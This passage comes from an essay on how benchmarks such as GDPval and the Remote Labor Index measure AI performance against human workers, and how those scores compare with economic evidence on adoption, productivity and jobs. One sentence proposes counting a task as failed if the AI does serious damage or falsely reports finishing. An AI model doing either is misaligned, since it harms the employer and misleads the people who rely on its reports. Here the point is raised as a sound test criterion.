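| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 14.0 | 71% |

The advertised 70% is GPT-5's relative gain from feedback. Feedback helped it complete another 14 jobs in every 100, but it still failed two thirds of the jobs. The jobs were also easy, because Upwork deliberately excluded complex work. Upwork says that such simple projects make up less than 6% of its sales.

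Yi and colleagues compared one attempt without feedback with two attempts with it, so the study cannot isolate the value of the expert's advice, since some agents might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. But some failed jobs never got a second attempt, which may make the gain look too small. Upwork also has a commercial interest in showing that AI needs freelancers. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may need less help or use it better.

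### What mixed work should score

On the autonomy scale of Morris and colleagues, a job that GPT-5 completed after feedback supports Level 4 at most, because the AI drove the work and a person guided it. If the two had worked as equals, it would be Level 3. Only the 19.6% of jobs that GPT-5 completed at the first attempt could count towards Level 5, full autonomy. Even counting those is generous, because a freelancer had to check every job to find out which had succeeded.

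Testers could make the difference visible by running the same jobs under three conditions and publishing a separate score for each:

| Condition | What a person may do | What counts as success | Highest level supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | assign the work | the first submission is good enough to use unchecked | 5 |
| Review only | accept or reject the work without giving reasons | the first or second submission is good enough | 4 |
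| Correction | explain or repair errors | the final version is good enough | 4, or 3 if the work is shared equally |

Allowing two submissions in both the review and correction conditions would separate the benefit of a second attempt from that of advice, which the Upwork study could not do. In all three conditions, a job should count as a failure if the AI does serious damage while doing it or falsely reports that it has finished.

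Suppose the cold-storage firm's AI drafts 100 supply contracts. Sixty are fit to sign at the first attempt, another six after a rejection without reasons and a second attempt, and 16 more after a lawyer explains the mistakes. A claim that the AI works autonomously should rest on the 60 from the first attempt.

An exception seems fair if the firm has a second lawyer approve every contract its own lawyer drafts. The AI should then be allowed the same review, and 66 becomes the relevant number. "Highly autonomous" would then mean the AI needs no more help than a competent professional in the same job. To test this, an employer would have to give the AI a whole responsibility, such as keeping the firm's supply contracts up to date, and let it work out which contracts to draft and which files it needs.

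## How "outperform" and "most" become numbers

Testers who agree on the tasks, the graders and the amount of human help still have to decide what score counts as outperforming people. The same results can lead to opposite verdicts depending on the score they choose.

### The score an equally good worker would get

An AI draws level with people at 50% only if graders never call a tie. Suppose two workers are equally good, and graders call a tie in a share *t* of their comparisons. Each worker wins half of the rest, so at parity

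win rate = (1 − t) / 2

win-or-tie rate = (1 + t) / 2

The next table applies the second formula to GDPval. The scores for the two GPT-5.2 models come from Brand and Burnham, Claude's from Patwardhan and colleagues, and GPT-5.5's from OpenAI.

| Model | Wins | Ties | Losses | Wins or ties | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | not published | not published | 52.4% | 47.6% | at least 50% |
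| GPT-5.2 | 50% | 21% | 29% | 71% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60% | 14% | 26% | 74% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | not published | not published | 15.1% | 84.9% | not known |

GPT-5.2 Pro was 17 points above parity. GPT-5.2 lost far fewer comparisons than it won, though it would look even on a chart that shows only wins, because it won exactly half. Claude Opus 4.1 lost more than half of its comparisons, so it was below parity whatever its tie rate. GPT-5.5 was above parity unless graders called ties in about 70% of its comparisons, which is very unlikely given the earlier tie rates.

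These parity lines use the tie rate between an AI and a human. Two professionals with similar training might produce more similar work and tie more often, which would raise the line. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% would still be above it unless two equally good experts tied in at least 48% of comparisons.

Counting each tie as half a win avoids the problem, because parity is then always 50%. GPT-5.2 scores 60.5% by this method, and GPT-5.2 Pro scores 67%. Elo ratings treat ties the same way, so equal ratings mean parity.

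The choice of grader can still change the verdict. Human experts gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3% wins or ties on GDPval, which is above parity unless more than about 35% of its comparisons were ties. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists the preview version of the same model at 962 on GDPval-AA v2, where AI judges do the grading and human performance was set at 1000. Other models' ratings in that paper are about 40 to 60 points lower than in June, so it is safer to read 962 as "roughly level with humans" than as "worse than humans".

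### What a second freelancer would score

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index (RLI), below the 50% that would mean parity with the freelancers who made the reference deliverables. But another freelancer might not reach 50% either. The professional who made each reference deliverable also supplied the brief and input files, and may have learned things from the client that the brief leaves out. A newcomer working under the AI's conditions could not ask questions. Mazeika and colleagues also filtered the projects for quality.

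Ties could instead raise a second freelancer's score, because two competent designers can each produce a logo the client would accept. If graders called 60% of such pairs equally good and ties counted in full, a freelancer as good as the original would score 80%, which is the 60% tied plus half of the remaining 40%.

Nobody seems to have measured how a typical freelancer would score. Scale Labs' leaderboard lists only AI systems. Hiring new freelancers for 60 randomly chosen projects would cost about $38,000 at the original average price and would measure their score to within about 13 percentage points. That is imprecise, but it could show whether Fable 5.2 does about half as well as a typical freelancer or nearly as well.

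### Average score or majority of tasks

OpenAI's charter refers to outperforming humans at "most" work, which suggests counting the tasks on which an AI is better. GDPval's headline score instead pools the comparisons from all tasks. The two methods can rank AIs in opposite orders. In this invented example, each AI attempts 100 tasks and there are no ties.

| | Win rate on 40 tasks | Win rate on the other 60 | Average win rate | Tasks on which it usually wins |
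|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | 95% | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| Second AI | 10% | 55% | 37% | 60% |

The first AI has the higher average, but only the second outperforms people on most tasks. An employer would probably prefer the first, because it is reliable on 40 tasks, while the second is little better than a coin toss on its 60.

The GDPval paper may contain a real example. Patwardhan and colleagues report that 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's deliverables won or tied. They also report that model deliverables matched or beat the experts' in "just over half the tasks". They don't explain how they counted tasks, or whether the second figure refers to Claude alone. Both figures could be correct for Claude if it did slightly better than the experts on a narrow majority of tasks and much worse on the others.

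A pooled score does set limits on the number of tasks. Let *A* be the average and *m* the share of tasks on which the AI succeeds in at least half of the comparisons. The average is highest if the AI succeeds every time on those tasks and almost half the time on the rest, so

A ≤ m + (1 − m) / 2, and therefore m ≥ 2A − 1

For GPT-5.5's 84.9%, this gives at least 70% of GDPval tasks, so it matched or beat the experts on most of them, however its successes were distributed. GPT-5.2 Pro's 60% win rate guarantees only that it usually won on 20% of tasks, although the true share could be much higher.

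OpenAI could replace these limits with a direct count, since the original study had nine comparisons per task. Such a count would also contain errors, because an AI with a true win rate of 60% on a task would lose most of nine independent comparisons about 27% of the time.

### Which humans the AI has to beat

GDPval's experts were more accomplished than typical workers. They averaged 14 years of experience and needed a record of professional recognition, promotion and management responsibility. The RLI's freelancers had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork, little more than a year of full-time work, although many presumably had experience elsewhere.

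The Elo model shows how much the choice could matter. Imagine that an expert's work beats a median worker's in 70% of comparisons, which is odds of 7 to 3. An AI beats the expert's work in 40%, which is odds of 2 to 3. In this model the odds multiply:

(2/3) × (7/3) = 14/9, or a win rate of about 61%

With the same deliverables, the AI loses to the expert but beats the median worker. The 70% figure is invented, because OpenAI does not appear to have asked ordinary workers to do the GDPval tasks. Giving those tasks to several professionals with different levels of experience would provide the real figure and show how often two humans tie.

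It would also help with Google DeepMind's levels, which compare AI with percentiles of skilled adults. If testers picked one skilled adult at random for each task, and graders made no mistakes, the AI's win rate would equal its average percentile. An AI that won 90% of the time would be at the 90th percentile on average. GDPval's experts were not chosen at random, so GPT-5.5's 84.9% does not place it at the 85th percentile of accountants, nurses or any other group. Its position among all skilled workers could well be higher.

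A LessWrong post, *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta*, shows how much the date when AI outperforms humans can depend on which humans it is compared with. On technical and scientific benchmarks, it puts AI ahead of average humans in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025. According to the post, data on human performance are sparse. One objection is that employers still hire all three groups, so the labels must describe something narrower, such as the complexity of the tasks AI can do. This is a fair criticism of the labels, though employment also depends on costs, regulation and other things the benchmarks don't measure.

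### How certain the scores are

The scores also have margins of error. For a test with *N* tasks and *k* comparisons per task, a rough 95% margin for a score *p* is

1.96 × √( p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (k − 1)r)/k )

Here *r* measures how similar results are on the same task, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always identical). With 220 tasks and nine comparisons each, GPT-5.5's margin of error would be 1.6 percentage points if *r* were 0, 2.9 if it were 0.3, and 4.7 if it were 1. OpenAI has not published *r*, and Brand and Burnham note that the number of graders in the later evaluations is also unknown.

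Hiring more graders would reduce the margin only slightly. If *r* is 0.3, even unlimited comparisons per task would lower it only from 2.9 points to 2.6. Using all 1,320 GDPval tasks instead of the 220 public ones would lower it to about 1.2.

Grading mistakes also pull scores towards 50%. GDPval's graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. If one deliverable in each pair is always better, and graders make mistakes independently, that level of agreement means each grader is wrong about 18% of the time. An AI that was better than the expert on every task would win only about 82% of comparisons. Taking the majority verdict of three graders would raise this to about 92%.

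The real ceiling is probably higher than 82%, because graders make fewer mistakes when the difference in quality is large. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, but it would have won at least 18% on average if graders always had an 18% chance of preferring the worse deliverable. An AI that was always slightly better than the experts might still fail a rule that requires a pooled win rate of 95%.

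On the RLI, three graders vote on each project. If each were wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be wrong about 2.8% of the time, or on about seven of the 240 projects. Some of these errors would cancel out.

Scale Labs gives no confidence interval for the automation rate. This makes sense if the score describes only those 240 projects, but a claim about freelance work in general needs one. Fable 5.2's margin of error is about six points either way, so its score is clearly below one half. A model would need to complete about 136 of the 240 projects, or 57%, to score clearly above one half.

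Zapier reports that AutomationBench scores typically vary by no more than 1% from run to run. But the total can stay the same while the AI succeeds on different tasks each time, as the inconsistent results on APEX-Agents suggest. Testers who want to count the tasks an AI can do reliably therefore have to publish results for each task over several runs.

None of these margins accounts for the designers' choice of tasks, which could make a score differ from the true figure for all paid work by much more than the formula suggests.

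### Published thresholds

Economic definitions of AGI rarely specify all the numbers a test needs. Google DeepMind's levels specify a percentile but not a share of tasks, and OpenAI's charter specifies neither. The $100 billion figure in OpenAI's former agreement with Microsoft was exact but unrelated to human performance.

Epoch AI's workplace test sets the threshold for a single task at meeting 100% of its requirements. Hong and colleagues expect larger economic effects as AI reaches this threshold on more tasks, because a person still has to correct work that falls short. On this reasoning, going from 65% to 95% may save an employer some time, but the task still needs a person until AI reaches 100%. The threshold does not specify how many tasks AI must take over before it has automated a job.

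Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* suggests tracking that number for AI research. It divides the work of a leading AI company's researchers into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The ratings are Epoch's own judgments, and the list is a first attempt based on published literature and brainstorming.

Counting automated tasks on this scale requires another cutoff. If a third of the tasks were rated 5 and another third were rated 4, the automated share would be one third or two thirds, depending on whether a 4 counts. Epoch proposes tracking the share over time, so the exact cutoff matters less than it would in a definition of AGI.

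### Four rules applied to the latest results

The table below tests the latest GDPval, RLI and Epoch results against four possible rules. All tasks count equally. The 90% in the last rule is arbitrary, meant to represent a demanding reading of "most".

| Rule | GDPval: GPT-5.5, 84.9% wins or ties | RLI: Fable 5.2, 41.3% of projects | Epoch: no task done to employee standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as the human standard on average | pass | fail | fail |
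| At least as good on more than half of tasks | pass, on at least 70% | fail | fail |
| Better on more than half of tasks | unknown, because OpenAI gives no separate win rate | fail | fail |
| At least as good 90% of the time | fail | fail | fail |

GPT-5.5 passes two rules and fails one on the same set of results. It narrowly fails the 90% rule, since its true score could be as high as 89.6% under the largest of the three margins above. One of OpenAI's later models might pass, but none of them has an official GDPval score.

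The RLI result fails every rule, but RLI compares Fable 5.2 with the freelancers who made the reference deliverables. If other freelancers scored only 40% under the same conditions, Fable 5.2 would be about as good as they are, and the first verdict in its column would change. The other three verdicts would stay the same because they depend on the share of projects the AI completes as well as the original freelancer did.

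The choice of threshold affects Epoch's column least, because a model with no passes fails under every rule. The newer models Hong tested in November also had no passes, although the evidence covers only a small part of one organisation's work.

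## Whether test scores agree with what happens in the economy

Experts judged GPT-5.5's work at least as good as a professional's in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons, yet AI has changed the US economy much less than people might expect from that score. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence for the Federal Reserve, mostly in June 2026. They found small and mixed effects on the labour market and small effects on productivity. Productivity growth had risen, but they think the causes mostly predate generative AI.

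Part of the mismatch comes from misreading the score. The occupations GDPval covers earn only about 29% of US wages, and the test supplies instructions and files that employees often have to find for themselves. The rest may be because employers are slow to adopt AI that can already do much of this work, or because the tests overstate how well AI would do in a real job. If slow adoption is the obstacle, the economic effects should keep growing even if models stop improving, whereas larger effects will require better models if the tests overstate ability.

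### Evidence for slow adoption

Patwardhan and colleagues cite electricity and computers as precedents. Rinehart (2026) told a US Senate committee why electricity took so long to help manufacturers. Owners had built their factories around a large central engine that drove the machines through belts. Electricity made a different kind of factory possible, but owners had to redesign theirs to benefit. An office that buys AI subscriptions may similarly gain little until it changes who does which tasks and who checks them.

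*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 25.0% of US establishments use AI, based on Census Bureau data in a Goldman Sachs tracker. The share is above 60% in computing and publishing. The survey asks about use in any business function, so a firm where one person drafts emails with AI presumably counts. Adoption is slow compared with the test scores, but it is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms predicted six months earlier.

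Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, told the Chinese business outlet Yicai in July 2026 that perhaps 10% of firms had worked out how to get large productivity gains from AI. He said most had not really started using it, and others were temporarily less productive because they had hired people to explore AI before it increased their output. Economists use the term J-curve for an early fall followed by a rise.

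Low adoption may mean that employers are missing out, but some may have tried AI and found the results too poor. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates which tasks AI could speed up and compares them with Anthropic's data on Claude use. A language model played a worker, split each task into steps and estimated how much time a chatbot would save on each step. The estimated saving was at least 25% for 7,159 tasks, and 79.4% of these had little or no Claude use.

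People used Claude for about 21% of the tasks with a large predicted time saving and, if the study covered most of O\*NET's tasks, for only about 5% of the others. This fits slow adoption, in which people start with suitable work but leave most of it for later. But the study did not measure time saved by real workers, and much of the difference is between office work and physical work.

Wan and colleagues identify privacy and proprietary systems as the main obstacles to further savings, apart from limits such as the need for physical contact. These obstacles don't clearly support either side of the dispute. GDPval leaves out tasks that involve them, so its scores may overstate what AI can do in a typical office. But an employer could remove some of them by giving AI secure access to its systems.

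### Evidence that the tests overstate ability

Hong and colleagues at Epoch AI expect little economic effect from work that meets only 65% of an employer's requirements. They give three general reasons why benchmark scores outpace economic effects. Designers often compare models with earlier models instead of people, choose tasks that are easy to grade, and publish tests that developers then train for. The first reason does not apply to GDPval, which uses human work as its standard. The second applies only partly, because experts grade GDPval by hand, although its tasks still have to be self-contained. The third may apply, because the requests are public and training on them could have raised the later scores.

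Slow adoption does not easily explain Epoch's own experience. Its staff know the latest models well and have tried to automate their work, but of the tasks they tested, only basic chart-making met their standard. Epoch is one small research organisation, though, and an insurance company with thousands of routine documents might be able to automate much more.

The gap between AI helping with a task and taking it over may be large in most jobs. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) used language models to rate how far AI agents could take over tasks in 146 countries. By these ratings, people could delegate at least part of the work in tasks that make up 35.2% of working time worldwide, but could fully delegate tasks that make up only 2.5%. Most of the tasks that agents could take over completely need about twelve minutes of a person's time.

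Economic effects could also be small so far even if the tests are accurate and adoption is quick. According to Windfall Trust, the economist Philip Trammell argues that automation has a large effect only after AI can do most of the tasks in a sequence. Until then, people have to do the steps in between. On this theory, economic effects arrive later than a count of automated tasks would suggest, but then grow faster.

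### Output and productivity

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, published in November, Furman (2026) estimated how much AI had raised US output. He used FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, to simulate what would have happened if spending on data centres and their equipment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, spending above that trend had reached 1.3% of GDP, but Furman assumes that 75% of it went on imports, which don't add to US output. He therefore estimates that this spending raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or about 0.6% with the effect of the accompanying stock market boom included.

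Both figures measure demand, so the model would give the same result for idle data centres if companies spent as much on them and share prices rose as far. The estimates therefore cannot show whether AI does office work well. Furman sees early signs of higher productivity, but he calls them "debatable and not large" and leaves them out of the simulation. In July he had suggested that AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. Productivity grew by an average of 2.1% a year over that period, or roughly 14% altogether.

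Other readings of the productivity data differ more. In February, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported the view that the economy was already entering the "harvest phase" of the J-curve, after productivity growth doubled in 2025. In July, Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai that growth had slowed again in 2026 and that he saw no AI miracle in the figures.

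Even an agreed productivity figure would not settle the dispute. GPT-5 needs a success rate of about 24% on GDPval's public tasks to pay for the expert's review. Above that rate, each extra point of success saves about 1% of what the expert would have cost. If GDPval's occupations earn 29% of US wages and a quarter of employers use AI, the total saving is roughly

0.29 × 0.25 × (share of this work that those employers give to AI) × (success rate − 0.24)

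| Explanation | Success rate in real jobs | Share of the work given to AI | Saving in US wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption | 84.9% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Overstated ability | 30% | 100% | 0.4% |

The inputs are rough. The calculation keeps GPT-5's price and review time, and assumes that employers who use AI pay a quarter of all wages. But it shows that a very capable AI that people rarely use can have the same effect on the economy as a weak one that they use all the time.

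### Layoffs and hiring

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The total equals roughly 0.13% of US jobs. The count includes only announced layoffs, so it misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Goldman's model estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June.

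The count may also include layoffs that have little to do with AI. Mihov thinks some technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and now use AI as an excuse to cut jobs. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks job cuts, says companies may be putting the money for those jobs into AI, whether or not AI does the work. His firm's monthly count of cuts blamed on AI fell from a record 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October. AI did not become less capable in those five months, so the count is a poor measure of what AI can do.

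Payroll records provide better evidence. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll software company, to compare workers of the same age in occupations with more and less exposure to AI. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the more exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to the less exposed ones, after controlling for events that affected a whole firm.

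The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* extends the data to June 2026 and puts the gap at 19%. Employers mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses. The gap persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or control for exposure to higher interest rates, but it shrinks when they control for education. Some of it began before generative AI, and national surveys show a weaker pattern. The researchers present the result as an early indicator, not as proof that AI caused the decline.

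Studies of recent graduates seem to disagree. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13% among the graduates most exposed to AI. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no unusual rise in unemployment in summer 2026. Fairlie and Wu used a national household survey to compare recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. Their conclusion did not change when they included people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed.

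Both results could be right, because the Census paper concerns the most exposed graduates, and an effect on them could disappear in an average across all graduates. The paper also attributes part of the fall in earnings to graduates moving into lower-paying sectors, who would not count as unemployed. Brookings still considers it premature to claim that AI is harming particular groups of workers.

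The evidence from freelance platforms is older. In late 2025, Windfall Trust reported that the freelance market had changed little since generative AI arrived. Earlier experiments had found much larger effects, but only for writing and research, which make up a small part of freelance work. The best agent could then complete only 2.5% of Remote Labor Index projects, which was consistent with the small change in the market. Data on demand for the same kinds of work since Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% would be a much better test of whether the score predicts changes in the market.

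### Comparing AI measures with outcomes by occupation

In March 2026, Anthropic compared its usage data with employment forecasts and outcomes. For each occupation, it calculated the share of working time spent on tasks that AI could speed up and that people already use Claude for at work, counting augmentation half as much as automation. Computer programmers had the highest share, at 75%. Occupations with no measured use employed 30% of workers.

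The Bureau of Labor Statistics' forecast of job growth from 2024 to 2034 was 0.6 percentage points lower for every ten points of additional coverage. The exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues showed no such relationship on their own. Usage data may therefore contain information about jobs that ability ratings lack. But the bureau's figures are forecasts, and Anthropic acknowledges that the bureau's past forecasts were little better than extending existing trends.

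Anthropic compared the unemployment rates of the quarter of workers with the highest coverage and workers with none. The gap between the two rates had not changed by a statistically significant amount since the release of ChatGPT. The method could detect only changes of about one percentage point or more, so a smaller effect could exist. Young people became 14% less likely to start a job in the most exposed occupations, though this result was barely statistically significant.

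Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks. Where AI mostly assists workers, employment was flat or rising. Goldman also found a statistically significant link between AI adoption and weaker payroll growth across industries outside manufacturing. But an industry in trouble might adopt AI to cut costs, so the weak growth could have led to adoption rather than resulted from it.

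As a sign of what people hand over to agents, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, used about 888,000 published instruction files that tell AI agents how to do particular jobs. They measured how closely the files' descriptions matched the tasks of 748 occupations. The resulting index had a rank correlation of 0.56 with ratings of AI ability but only 0.26 with Claude use. People seem to build agents mainly for work that AI is good at, as the slow-adoption explanation predicts.

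The evidence is indirect because a language model rated AI's ability from task descriptions, and a published file does not show that anyone relies on the agent. The files come from GitHub, a software-sharing site where many contributors are technically skilled early adopters. Among occupations that require at least a master's degree, the index falls as pay rises. Lee and colleagues suggest that these professionals' work may be hard to specify in advance, which would limit AI's ability to do it, or that they may have more freedom to decide when to automate it, which would affect adoption.

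None of these studies compares pass rates from an actual work test with later changes in employment.

### Data that would separate the two explanations

Researchers could follow a fixed list of tasks with known pass rates at many employers. They would record when each employer handed a task to AI, how often staff redid the work, and whether they later took the task back. The two explanations predict different results:

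| Situation | If adoption is slow | If tests overstate ability |
|---|---|---|
| An employer has used AI for years | staff have handed over most tasks with high pass rates | staff still redo much of the AI's work on those tasks |
| The employer keeps the same model for a year | delegation keeps growing | delegation soon levels off |
| A much better model arrives | little changes at first | staff quickly hand over tasks that now meet their standard |

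The comparison should use tasks at the same employer, because firms differ in their access to AI and willingness to use it. Suppose AI passes 80% of tests on one group of tasks and 40% on another. If staff hand over the first group sooner and keep delegating it, the tests predict real use, and any remaining delay probably comes from adoption. If they hand over both groups equally slowly, or keep taking the first group back, the pass rates don't measure something that matters at work.

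The tasks would have to be similar in legal restrictions, privacy and the seriousness of a mistake, since any of these can delay handing work to AI even when AI does it well. Researchers would also need to record which tasks come before and after each one. If Trammell is right, a person may keep doing a task on which AI has a high pass rate until AI can also do the tasks around it.
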